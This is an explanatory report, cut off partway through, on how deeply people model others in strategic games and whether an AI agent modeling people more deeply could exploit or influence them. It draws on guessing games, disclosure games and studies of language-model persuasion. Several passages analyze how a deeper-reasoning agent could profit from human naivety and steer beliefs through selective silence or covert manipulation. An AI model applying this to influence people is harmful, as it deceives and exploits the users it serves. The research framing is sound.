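# Depth of Partner Modeling and an AI Agent's Capacity to Influence People

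## What modeling depth is and what counts as influence

Modeling depth is the number of nested steps in reasoning about what someone else expects and will do. A poker player may ask what cards her opponent holds, what he thinks she holds, and what he thinks she thinks he holds. Economists and psychologists have studied this kind of reasoning since the 1990s, mostly with simple games. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) concludes that most people take one to three steps.

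People may reason only a few steps ahead, but a computer program isn't bound by that limit. Does an agent that reasons further than people gain power over them? Game-playing software offers a precedent. The standard chess program planned against an opponent who never errs, but researchers later saw that a program with knowledge of real players' limits could get better results (Albrecht and Stone, 2018, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*). "Power" can mean two things here. An agent may gain more from an encounter than the person does, or it may change what the person believes and does, and either can happen without the other.

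### Partner models

A partner model is an agent's internal account of another party's beliefs, aims and likely actions. Albrecht and Stone define it generally as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other party, such as its next action or current goal. One of the oldest examples is "fictitious play", a method from 1951 in which each player counts the other's past moves and uses the proportions as the odds for the next one. These counts don't represent any beliefs, so a partner model can be useful with hardly any depth. Recursive reasoning is only one of the seven families of methods in Albrecht and Stone's survey.

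Theory of mind is the further ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or change what others do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a proposed scoring scheme for general AI, illustrates it with a can of Pringles that has moldy chips inside. Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the question is whether she knows about the mold. She does not, and answering correctly requires separating what she believes from what one knows oneself. A question about what the cashier thinks Mary knows would add a step.

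To turn a partner model into a decision, an agent needs a best response, which is the action that best serves its goals given what it expects the other party to do. An agent can act rationally on a mistaken expectation and still choose badly, and the two main theories of limited depth start from that possibility.

### Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

Level-k reasoning begins with a level-0 player, who does no strategic thinking at all. This player either picks at random or, as *Who is Strategic?* puts the alternative, takes a fixed action that stands out as focal. Write a(k) for the action of a level-k player and BR for "best response to". Then

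a(k) = BR(a(k−1))

so that level 1 best-responds to level 0, level 2 to level 1, and so on up. There may be no level-0 players in the room. In the reading that Crawford and colleagues prefer, level 0 is the naive picture of other people in a level-1 player's head, and so also in a level-2 player's picture of a level-1 player. Every higher level still rests on it, which makes the choice of level 0 the most consequential assumption in many applications.

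A level-k player is certain that the partner stands exactly one level down. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, dropped that certainty. In their version players differ in how many steps they take, and the share who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

The single parameter τ is the average number of steps. They argued for this shape from working memory. A player at step k has to do all the computations of the lower steps and then combine them, so each further step should lose more people than the last. A player at level k knows the relative shares of the levels below but believes that nobody else thinks as far. Her beliefs are therefore the true distribution, cut off below her own level and rescaled to add up to one:

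g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)] for h < k, and g_k(h) = 0 for h ≥ k

Camerer and colleagues suggest τ = 1.5 as a working value for many games. At that value, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% at higher levels. A level-2 player considers only levels 0 and 1, so she believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. A level-3 player believes that roughly 28% are at level 0, 41% at level 1 and 31% at level 2.

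The two theories differ on how accurate a very deep thinker's beliefs are. In the cognitive hierarchy, beliefs get closer to the truth as k rises, until players at k and k+1 steps believe the same things and choose the same actions. Further steps then neither help nor hurt. Under strict level-k reasoning, beliefs get worse, because a level-8 player, for example, is sure of meeting a level-7 player when almost nobody is at level 7.

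### Why one step above the partner is enough

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of the problem. Suppose both players treat paper as the obvious move, so that a(0) is paper. Level 1 then plays scissors to beat paper, level 2 plays rock to beat scissors, and level 3 plays paper again to beat rock, after which the cycle repeats.

| Agent | Partner at level 0 (paper) | Partner at level 1 (scissors) | Partner at level 2 (rock) |
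|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (scissors) | wins | ties | loses |
| Level 2 (rock) | loses | wins | ties |
| Level 3 (paper) | ties | loses | wins |

Against a level-0 partner, level 1 wins, level 2 loses and level 3 ties. The level-2 agent has made no error of logic. It has reasoned correctly about a player who is not there. In every column the winner stands one step above the partner. (A level-4 agent would beat level 0 as well, but only because three moves bring the cycle back round to scissors.)

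Calibration to the partner is how closely the depth an agent assumes in a partner matches the depth that partner actually uses. Depth sets the range of partners an agent could match if it knew how deeply each one reasons. An agent capable of ten steps that correctly takes its partner for level 0 will play scissors and win, as a level-1 agent would. It would use the other nine steps only against a deeper partner.

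Uncertainty about the partner's level can also change a player's best move. Suppose again that level-0 players throw paper, and that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. In the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects paper with probability 0.4 and scissors with probability 0.6. Rock is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to her, scissors 0.4 and paper −0.6, so she throws scissors. This beats a level-0 partner, whereas a strict level-k player at level 2 throws rock and loses to that partner. With these numbers, a player in the cognitive hierarchy switches to rock only at level 3.

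An agent can learn its opponent's depth of modeling over repeated rounds. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) simulated agents that do this. Each agent predicts the opponent's next move separately for each order of theory of mind it can use, and assigns the higher orders a confidence between 0 and 1. If its confidence in a deeper prediction falls, it can use a shallower one instead. The k-ToM agents that later researchers matched against human players also learn about their opponents in repeated play. Lin and Palfrey, in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, added this kind of learning to the cognitive hierarchy for games in which players see earlier moves and revise their view of how sophisticated the others are.

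Papers in this literature number modeling depth differently. In de Weerd and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors example, a zero-order agent remembers that its opponent mostly played paper and answers with scissors. That is already a best response, so their order 0 corresponds to level 1, and their order 2 to level 3. A second-order result therefore concerns an agent one step deeper than a level-2 result does. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale of "depth of mentalizing" that starts at −1, for an agent that considers only its own policy.

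Wagner and colleagues also argue that choosing a depth is a separate task from reasoning correctly once the depth is set. An agent can fail by modeling the other party too shallowly, by modeling it when there was no need, or by drawing the wrong inference at the right depth. Too little depth can cause an agent to miss malicious intent, and too much in a cooperative task can lead it to suspect harm where there is none. Neither depth nor calibration helps against a partner who plays rock, paper and scissors at random with equal odds, because an agent can gain an advantage only from regularities in its partner's play.

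### Winning, persuading and manipulating

Predicting people can be very profitable even if it changes no one's mind. *Behavior in Strategic Settings* (2019) analyzed more than a million rock-paper-scissors matches from a Facebook application that showed players their opponents' past throws. Players reacted to that information, which made their own throws partly predictable. An opponent who best-responded to the pattern would have won almost 42% of throws, while experienced players won about 35%. At a dollar a throw, that opponent would have gained an average of about 14 cents per throw, compared with 1.5 cents for experienced players. The opponent would only have needed to predict what the other players were already going to do, without influencing them.

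Influence is a change in a person's beliefs or actions caused by the agent, whatever the means. By that definition, winning a single round of rock-paper-scissors involves no influence. In repeated play, however, winning can involve influence. For example, an agent might throw rock for several rounds to get its opponent to throw paper, and then win with scissors.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing what someone believes or does, and divides it by process. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up under the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny, and includes deception, which plants a false belief. Coercion and nudging are separate categories, because coercion removes options and nudging changes how they are presented. *Manipulation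 in politics* (Noggle, 2021) counts persuasion, manipulation, coercion and physical force as forms of power, since each can get people to do something they were not at first inclined to do.

Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts their proposals into three rough groups. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason, often because it is hidden. This fits misdirection well but nagging badly, since the target of nagging knows exactly what is going on. The second equates manipulation with trickery, which doesn't account well for peer pressure, where nobody need be deceived. The third treats manipulation as pressure short of coercion, which leaves out trickery. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers both trickery and pressure by saying that manipulation works either by deception or by playing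 on a supposed weakness, but nobody has explained what the two have in common. His definition is still the most workable for experiments, and this report stays close to it, using "manipulation" to mean influence that works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving reasons the person can assess. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise puts vulnerabilities in people's judgment at the center and adds that the manipulator often works covertly.

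In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found no consensus definition of manipulation by AI systems and instead proposed four axes: whether training gives the system an incentive to change people, whether it reliably acts on that incentive, how unaware people are of the attempt, and whether the attempt harms them. Awareness depends on how deeply people model the agent. To notice a covert attempt, they have to form some view of what the agent is trying to make them think, and they can't do that if they model it as a simple source of information. Simulations with nested-belief planning models show in detail the effects of this difference in modeling depth between agent and person.

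Deliberate influence also requires planning how to change someone's mind, which a count of nested steps doesn't measure. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish this planning from predicting what is in someone's mind. Planning theory of mind means finding out what a person knows and wants, then choosing how to change those states so that the person acts as desired. In their example, someone who wants a friend to go vegan might first find out whether the friend cares about animal welfare, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking, and pick her argument accordingly. That can take a single nested step, whereas a level-5 player in a number game may never ask anyone a question.

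### What each kind of experiment can measure

Question-and-answer tests such as the Pringles item measure inference about a character in a story, so the system under test has no partner to influence. They also hardly measure calibration because, as Wagner and colleagues point out, the question usually makes the required depth obvious. *A Definition of AGI* requires human-level accuracy on two such tests, 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench.

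In strategic games, researchers can measure winnings directly but have to infer depth from the moves. The inference is weak in rock-paper-scissors, because a throw of scissors is consistent with level 1, level 4 or chance. It is stronger in games with many possible moves, such as guessing a number between 0 and 100, where each level has its own characteristic answer. Games in which players send messages come closer to testing influence, because one player's message can change another's action and the experimenter knows which messages were true. Level 0 is defined differently in these games. Crawford and colleagues describe models in which a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes the message.

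Persuasion trials measure influence directly. In the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants, people rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100, either chatted with a language model or read information cards, and rated the topic again. They also faced choices with real stakes, including a commitment of money. The researchers called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because both fair and manipulative arguments may contribute to a change in someone's rating. They measured manipulation separately by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages, and the count did not consistently predict how much people were persuaded.

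Such a trial cannot show that the persuader succeeded by modeling its partner. According to Moore and colleagues, memorized arguments, standard rhetorical techniques, or facts the person had not heard before could produce the same result. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to control what the persuader knows about the target and make success depend on using that knowledge.

### Three claims

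The step from shallow human reasoning to powerful machines rests on three claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

The first is that people's depth is limited and predictable. The evidence for a limit is stronger than the evidence for predictability. Top, Jonker and colleagues, in *Predictive Theory of Mind Models Based on Public Announcement Logic*, take an upper bound on human recursion as an established finding. But when Georganas, Healy and Weber compared the same people across games in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, their levels were fairly consistent within one family of similar games and showed virtually no correlation within another. It also matters why people stop at a given depth. Camerer and colleagues point to working memory and overconfidence. Crawford and colleagues suspect that people stop mainly because they expect others to go no further, though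 they grant that the evidence is inconclusive. If they are right, people who know they face a deep-reasoning machine may think harder, which would reduce the machine's advantage.

The second claim, that a deeper agent gains from this limit, has some theoretical support. In the message games that Crawford and colleagues review, "sophisticated" players, who take into account how many of the others reason at each level, may profit from exploiting level-k players. But part of their advantage is knowing those proportions, which is calibration as much as depth. In de Weerd and colleagues' simulations of four competitive games, first- and second-order agents clearly beat opponents with less theory of mind, and a third order added little. Experiments are needed to test whether the same holds against people and whether the gain extends beyond winning to influence.

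The third claim is that a depth score forecasts influence. Testing it means checking the score's predictive validity, which is how well a test score forecasts the real outcome it is meant to stand for. A valid score would be useful because a developer could run a depth test in an afternoon, before release and without exposing anyone to the system. For the score to be valid, depth would have to be part of what influences people, and the score would have to carry over from the test to conversations that look nothing like it. The human levels measured by Georganas and colleagues did not carry over even from one game to another.

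## Guessing games: how many steps ahead people think

Most of the evidence that people reason only a few steps ahead comes from games in which players pick a number. Researchers can also use the data from these games to calculate what an agent that reasons further ahead would have earned against real people.

### The beauty contest

In the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to p times the average. Players know p in advance, and it is often 2/3. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 described a newspaper competition in which readers had to pick the face closest to the average preference of all competitors.

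The average can't exceed 100, so with p = 2/3 the target can't exceed 67, and there is no point in naming a higher number. If everybody sees this, nobody names a number above 67, and the target can't exceed 44. Repeating the argument eventually rules out everything but zero. Zero for everyone is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which no player could do better by changing her own number alone. But zero is a good guess only if the other players have also carried the argument nearly to zero.

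Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with 166 people in ten sessions, with p set at 1/2, 2/3 or 4/3. Each group of 15 to 18 people played four rounds, and the winner of each round received 20 German marks, then about $13. The first round measures depth most cleanly because the players had not yet seen anyone else's guesses.

In the sessions with p below 1, nobody's first guess was zero and only 6% guessed under 10. The average first guess was 27 at p = 1/2 and 37 at p = 2/3. Nagel counted steps from 50, the average of a random guess, so a player at step n guesses 50·pⁿ. The first three steps are 25, 12.5 and 6.25 at p = 1/2, and about 33, 22 and 15 at p = 2/3. Almost half the guesses were near step 1 or step 2, with few in between, and only 6–10% were at step 3 or beyond.

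This count depends on the number players start from. If they started from 100, as in the elimination argument, the count for every player at p = 1/2 would be one step higher. Nagel rejected that reading, partly because at p = 4/3 a player starting from 100 would guess 100 after any number of steps, but guesses in those sessions also clustered at lower values.

The guess that would have done best against these players was about 13.5 at p = 1/2 and about 25 at p = 2/3. Both are near step 2, where a quarter or more of the players already were. An agent with unlimited depth could therefore have guessed only slightly better than many of the people in the room. (Guesses fell over the later rounds, but the most common depth, measured from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps.)

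### An average of 1.5 steps

Camerer and colleagues got their working value of 1.5 steps by fitting the cognitive hierarchy model to data from many games. Their estimates varied with the players and the game. According to Georganas and colleagues, averages in beauty contests were higher when the players were more educated, when the game was simpler, and when players also had to state what they expected others to do. Still, using one value of τ, the average number of steps, for all the games made the fit only a little worse.

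A deep thinker's best guess in this game differs greatly between the two theories of limited depth. The table shows the guess at each level for p = 2/3, assuming a large group and level-0 players who average 50.

| Level | Strict level-k | Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 22.3 |

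A strict level-5 player misses the best guess in Nagel's sessions by about 18 points. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player with no limit on her depth misses it by less than 3 points, because she accounts for most people stopping early. A level-3 player in the same model already guesses within two points of her, so almost all of her accuracy comes from knowing the mixture of players.

### The 11–20 money request game

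The beauty contest is an imperfect measure of depth because players may start reasoning from different points, some recognize the equilibrium, and a little doubt about the others changes the best guess. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a simpler game designed to avoid these problems. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive the amount they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

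The natural starting point is 20, the largest amount a player can be sure of getting. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on, which takes hardly any arithmetic to work out. These responses can remain best even when a player is somewhat unsure what others will choose. For example, a level-2 player who thinks everyone else will ask for either 19 or 20 should still ask for 18 as long as she expects more than 52.5% of them to choose 19.

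Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory, and asked them afterwards to explain their choices. With that distribution of requests, the expected payoff of asking for x is

x + 20 · P(the other player asks for x + 1)

For a request of 17, for example, this is 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23.0, since 30% of the students asked for 18.

| Request | Steps down from 20 | Share of students | Expected payoff (shekels) |
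|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 1% | 16.2 |
| 14 | 6 | 6% | 14.2 |
| 13 | 7 | 3% | 14.2 |
| 12 | 8 | 0% | 12.6 |
| 11 | 9 | 4% | 11.0 |

The payoff peaks at 17, three steps down. A fourth step earns 0.6 shekels less than that peak, a fifth earns 6.8 less and a ninth earns 12 less, a loss of more than half. The exact position of the peak is uncertain. If the share of students asking for 17 had exceeded the share asking for 18 by more than five percentage points, instead of two, 16 would have been the better request, and a sample of 108 is too small to establish a difference of that size. The drop after 16 is much more certain, because so few students asked for 16 that anyone asking for 15 would have had almost nobody to undercut.

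The first two steps of reasoning also earn little. Someone who takes them and asks for 18 expects only 0.4 shekels more than someone who takes the sure 20 without thinking about the other player.

The equilibrium strategy, which is to randomize and ask for 15 or 16 half of the time, would have earned about 20.3 shekels on average against these students, the same as they earned against each other. An agent could have found 17 just by counting earlier requests, without any nested reasoning. Its gain would have cost the other player nothing, since the bonus doesn't come out of her payoff, and would have involved no influence over her.

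The requests may exaggerate how many people reason deeply. Almost all students who asked for 18 or 19 explained their choice by steps of this kind, as did 77% of those who asked for 17. Those who asked for lower amounts often described their choice as a guess. Only one student explained 16 as four steps of reasoning, and nobody explained a request of 15 or less as five or more. Arad and Rubinstein fitted a model with levels 0 to 3 and random errors, and estimated that 39% of the players were at level 2 and 43% at level 3, with an error rate of 32%. The cognitive hierarchy model fitted the same data best with an average of 2.36 steps, clearly above 1.5, so even a group's average depth depends on the game.

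Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, also found very limited depth of reasoning, and repetition barely changed it. But under time pressure, choices moved closer to the equilibrium. Lindner and Sutter suggest that hurried players rely on intuition and feel less drawn to the high, safe numbers. The equilibrium puts a lot of weight on 15 and 16, so anyone who infers depth directly from the request could mistake hurried players for deeper thinkers.

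### Depth is not a stable trait

If a person's depth were a lasting characteristic, like height, an agent could measure it once and use it in every later encounter. Georganas and colleagues tested whether depth is lasting by having the same people play ten games without feedback. Four were "undercutting games", which resemble the 11–20 game. The other six were two-person guessing games, in which each player picks a number from her own permitted range and tries to match a given multiple of the other's number.

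They estimated one level for each person in each family of games. The two levels matched for 27.3% of people, while independent random levels would have matched for 29.4%. Players' rankings didn't carry over either. In 22.7% of all pairs of players, the same player had the higher level in both families, and in 25.0% the order reversed. The remaining pairs were tied in at least one family.

Players' levels were much more consistent across undercutting games than across guessing games. A player's level in one undercutting game matched her level in another 57.6% of the time, compared with 26.3% by chance. In the guessing games, levels matched 34.7% of the time, compared with 31.1% by chance. The share of players classed as level 1 also varied across the six guessing games, from 37% to 71%.

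The researchers gave everyone short quizzes on intelligence, memory, reading emotions from eyes, resisting tempting wrong answers, and bidding for a company, but the scores generally did not predict players' levels. Players at higher levels did not earn more money either. Level 2 was the most profitable because most players were at level 1.

Some earlier evidence gives more support to the idea of a stable trait. Georganas and colleagues mention a study of 22 games in which a person's average level in the first half of the games explained 37% of the variation in the second half. They also reanalyzed an older experiment with guessing games like theirs and found that levels matched 41.9% of the time. The players in that experiment had received longer instructions and passed a test on finding a best response, which may have prompted more of them to reason in levels. Georganas and colleagues conclude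 that only some settings trigger this kind of reasoning, and that little is known about which ones.

### Stakes and beliefs about the opponent

A person's depth can also change while the game stays almost the same. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, treat each further step as something with a cost and a value. The cost c(k) of step k reflects the person's ability, and the value v(k) depends on the payoffs of the game. She stops at the first step k for which

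c(k) ≤ v(k) but c(k+1) > v(k+1)

This gives the depth she understands. She will use less of it if she expects her opponent to stop early.

They tested the model on 120 students in Barcelona with a version of the 11–20 game that added a bonus of 10 tokens for a tie. The bonus for undercutting the other player by one was 20 tokens (€1) in some rounds and 80 tokens (€4) in others. Half of the students knew whether their opponent studied math and sciences or humanities, and the other half knew whether their opponent had scored high or low on a logic test.

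Students requested lower numbers when the bonus was larger, as the model predicts. Among the math and high-scoring students, the whole distribution shifted toward lower numbers in every comparison, and the differences were significant at the 1% level. Students also reasoned more steps ahead when they believed their opponent was more sophisticated, especially when the stakes were low. Another treatment tested whether people consider what their opponent expects. For example, a math student might play against a number that a humanities student had chosen for a game with another humanities student. These results were also consistent with the model.

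A larger bonus can lead players to ask for less without making them think more steps ahead. Consider a level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, who expects 40% of opponents to ask for 20 and 60% to ask for 19. With a bonus of 20 tokens, her expected payoff is 33 tokens if she asks for 19 and 30 if she asks for 18. With a bonus of 80, the expected payoffs are 57 and 66, so she switches to 18. The effect of the opponent's label is harder to explain this way, because the payoffs stay the same.

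The opponent effect fits the suspicion of Crawford and colleagues that people often stop early because they expect little from the other side.

### When people know they face a language model

People playing against a language model have little experience from which to judge how deeply it will reason. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) studied what such players assume. In April 2024, 72 university students played a beauty contest in groups of three, with p = 2/3 and a prize of £3. Later in the same session, having received no feedback, they played it again, knowing that their two opponents were ChatGPT and Claude.

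The average guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18.2 points on average, and 37.7% guessed higher, by 7.3 points on average. The share who guessed zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%, which accounted for much of the overall difference.

Everyone faced human opponents first, so some of the drop in guesses could come from having more time to think about the game. Barak and Costa-Gomes checked this by leaving out the one session in which the human version was the first task. The difference in average guesses then shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.153). The share guessing zero still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%, though that result was borderline (p = 0.066). This is weak evidence for a general downward shift and somewhat better evidence that a minority jump straight to the equilibrium.

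Eleven students chose zero against the models. Six wrote that they expected the models to be able to reason their way to zero, and four that they expected everyone to cooperate by picking zero and sharing the prize. The second reason is odd, because the three players would split the prize equally if they all chose any other number. Students who had shown strong strategic reasoning in other tasks seemed more likely to choose zero, but that group was very small, and the paper gives its size as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

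Both models had answered 50, the guess expected of a level-0 player. (These results do not cover newer models.) The students who expected deep reasoning were badly wrong, but the mistake did not hurt their results. With two opponents at 50, a student who guessed x faced a target of (2/3)(100 + x)/3. For x = 0 the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50, and the same calculation shows that every guess below 50 would have won.

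An agent that relied on data from games between people could make the opposite mistake and expect its human opponents to guess higher than they do. How much it should correct for this is uncertain, because the students were judging two early models, and people who have since used stronger models may have different expectations.

### Predicting a person and predicting a population

Researchers can now predict group behavior fairly well even in new games. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) gave a language model instructions describing different degrees of strategic reasoning and chose the mixture that best matched Arad and Rubinstein's data. They drew 1,500 games at random from 883,320 new variants and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the simulated players assigned 1.48 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the cognitive hierarchy did, and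 1.38 times as much as the equilibrium did. By this measure the cognitive hierarchy did no better than the equilibrium, so a theory that describes familiar games well can still predict behavior in new ones poorly.

A good forecast of a group's behavior leaves much uncertain about each member. In the 11–20 game, the best single prediction of a student's request is 17, and it is wrong 68% of the time. An agent that knows nothing about people can ask for 20 shekels and be sure of getting them. If it knows the distribution of requests, it can ask for 17 and earn 23.0 on average, a gain of 3. If it could foresee each student's exact request, it would ask for one less (or for 20 when the student asks for 11) and earn an average of 35.7, almost 13 more than with the distribution alone.

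How much of that larger sum an agent could collect depends on where its information comes from. Seeing someone play a very similar game can help considerably, as it did in the undercutting games. But a person's estimated level in one family of games predicted their level in another no better than chance.

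## Disclosure games: what senders gain when receivers take silence at face value

In the number games, an agent could profit from people's limited depth without changing their beliefs. When players communicate, one player can also use this limit to change what another believes. In a disclosure game, a sender knows something that matters to a receiver. She can reveal it or stay silent, but she can't lie, and the receiver then acts on what he has learned. AI persuaders that choose which facts to mention are in a similar position.

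### The unraveling argument

Suppose a seller knows the quality of her goods and can prove it at no cost. A seller with the best possible goods would prove it, because no buyer could assume anything better. Silence therefore rules out the best goods. A silent seller could then have second-best goods at most, so a seller who has those also gains by proving it. The same reasoning applies to each lower quality until only the worst is left, and a buyer who follows it to the end treats silence as proof of the worst. Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. It works only if the buyer knows that the seller has the information.

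In a simple disclosure game, a sender has a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and can reveal it or stay silent. She wants the receiver to guess as high as possible. A receiver who takes silence at face value treats it as carrying no information and guesses 3, the average. A sender who expects this guess hides a 1 or a 2 and reveals a 4 or a 5. A 3 gains her nothing either way, so we assume she reveals it. A receiver who reasons one step further expects this and guesses 1.5 when she is silent. A sender who expects that guess hides only a 1, so a receiver who reasons two steps further guesses 1.

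The table shows how much silence adds to the guess, compared with revealing the number.

| Receiver | Guess after silence | Sender holds 1 | Sender holds 2 | Sender holds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes silence at face value | 3 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| One step further | 1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Two steps further | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

A sender holding a 1 gains 2 points, half a point or nothing by staying silent, depending on the receiver. She doesn't need a partner model to decide, since no guess can be lower than 1 and silence can't hurt her. A sender holding a 2 has a harder decision. If some receivers guess 3 and the rest guess 1.5, hiding the 2 gains her points on average only when more than a third of them guess 3. If the rest guess 1, more than half have to guess 3. She therefore needs to know how many receivers take silence at face value. A sender who could reason through any number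 of steps, but assumed that receivers do the same, would always reveal a 2 and miss out on a point whenever she met a trusting receiver.

### Silence in the laboratory

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game and asked senders and receivers what they believed about each other. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so unraveling stopped partway. They withheld about as much as their expectations of receivers would predict, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers, however, were not skeptical enough about silence.

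A receiver might guess too high because he misjudges what senders hide, or because he judges correctly but fails to act on it. The answers that Jin and colleagues collected suggest misjudgment. Receivers mostly acted in line with their stated beliefs, but those beliefs were too generous and reflected too shallow a model of the senders.

Receivers showed this excess trust when they played without repeated feedback. A sender's advantage should therefore be safest with people she meets only once or who never learn what she hid. Moviegoers are harder to explain this way, because they see the film and find out what was hidden.

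### Films released without reviews

Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but sometimes they withhold it, a practice known as cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, studied all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American theaters between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them. Their average critics' score was about 30 out of 100, compared with about 50 for all films. By the unraveling argument, moviegoers should expect the worst from an unreviewed film, so withholding it should earn the studio nothing.

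The withheld films earned about 20–30% more in the United States than reviewed films of similar quality, after adjustments for budget, advertising, genre and other features. When Brown and colleagues instead matched withheld films with others that studios had been about equally likely to withhold, the premium was 35–55%. In the companion article *To Review or Not to Review* (2012), they estimated the premium at 10–30%.

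These figures don't prove that silence caused the extra revenue, because studios choose which films to withhold, and they never withheld a highly rated one. An awful film with a great trailer, for example, might be both a good candidate for withholding and a success at the box office. If such films explained the extra revenue, heavy marketing should have been associated with higher revenue for withheld films, but it was associated with lower revenue.

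Two other patterns fit the idea that moviegoers were misled. People who saw withheld films rated them about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than comparable reviewed films, as one would expect if they had hoped for something better. The premium was also weaker in foreign markets, especially Mexico, where films often opened after the American reviews had come out. If this reading is right, the studios influenced some people to buy tickets by exploiting a gap in their reasoning, without saying anything false.

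Brown and colleagues estimated depth of reasoning by fitting a cognitive hierarchy model in which film quality ranges from 0 to 100. Moviegoers at level 0 take silence at face value and expect a quality of 50, those at level 1 expect 25, and those at higher levels expect even less. They also used the model to estimate how many steps of reasoning the studios seemed to expect of moviegoers.

| | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
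|---|---|---|
| Share of films withheld | 6% | 18% |
| Opening-weekend premium in the data | 5.9% | 30.1% |
| Premium predicted by equilibrium | −10.1% | −7.5% |
| Premium predicted by cognitive hierarchy | 10.5% | 17.7% |
| Average steps taken by moviegoers | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Average steps studios expected of them | 100 | 5.0 |

The equilibrium model gets the sign of the premium wrong in both periods. The estimate of 1.6 steps for moviegoers in the early years is close to the laboratory average of 1.5, but its standard error is 9.9 steps, so the match is weak evidence. The observed premium of 5.9% in those years was also not statistically different from zero. The evidence for naive moviegoers comes almost entirely from 2006–2009, when their estimated number of steps falls to zero. Even that zero depends on how levels are numbered, because a moviegoer who thinks studios withhold films at random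 would usually be at level 1.

The estimates for the studios are also imprecise. In the early years, studios behaved as though moviegoers could reason almost without limit (100 was the highest value the researchers allowed), and they rarely withheld a film. Later they expected much less of moviegoers, withheld three times as large a share of their films, and earned a bigger premium on the withheld films. Brown and colleagues suggest that the studios were learning how naive their audience was, and think the studios still withheld too few films. On this account, the studios gained by assuming that moviegoers reasoned less deeply.

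It is less clear why the moviegoers didn't learn as well. Brown and colleagues suggest, but say they can't prove, that inexperienced moviegoers keep replacing disappointed ones, since people aged 12 to 24 buy a third of all tickets. A few large senders can accumulate experience with a population that keeps changing.

### Crawford's model of lying

Being able to lie gives senders more options, but it also gives receivers a reason to ignore them. Suppose the two sides have opposed interests and the sender can send any message without penalty. If the message carried information, the receiver would use it to his own benefit and the sender's harm, so the sender would do better to make it uninformative. In equilibrium, the receiver therefore ignores the message, yet lies between opponents do sometimes work.

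Vincent Crawford published a model of such lies in 2003 and explained it again in *Deceived while Rational* (2019). His main example is a simplified version of the D-Day landings. In 1944 the Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais. The Germans concentrated their defenses there, and the Allies landed in Normandy. It's puzzling that the Germans trusted a signal an enemy could so easily fake, and that the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't pretend to be heading for Normandy and take Calais, the better target.

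In the model, some players on each side use level-k reasoning that starts from a truthful sender and a trusting receiver. The others are "sophisticated" and best-respond to the actual mix of types, including other sophisticated players.

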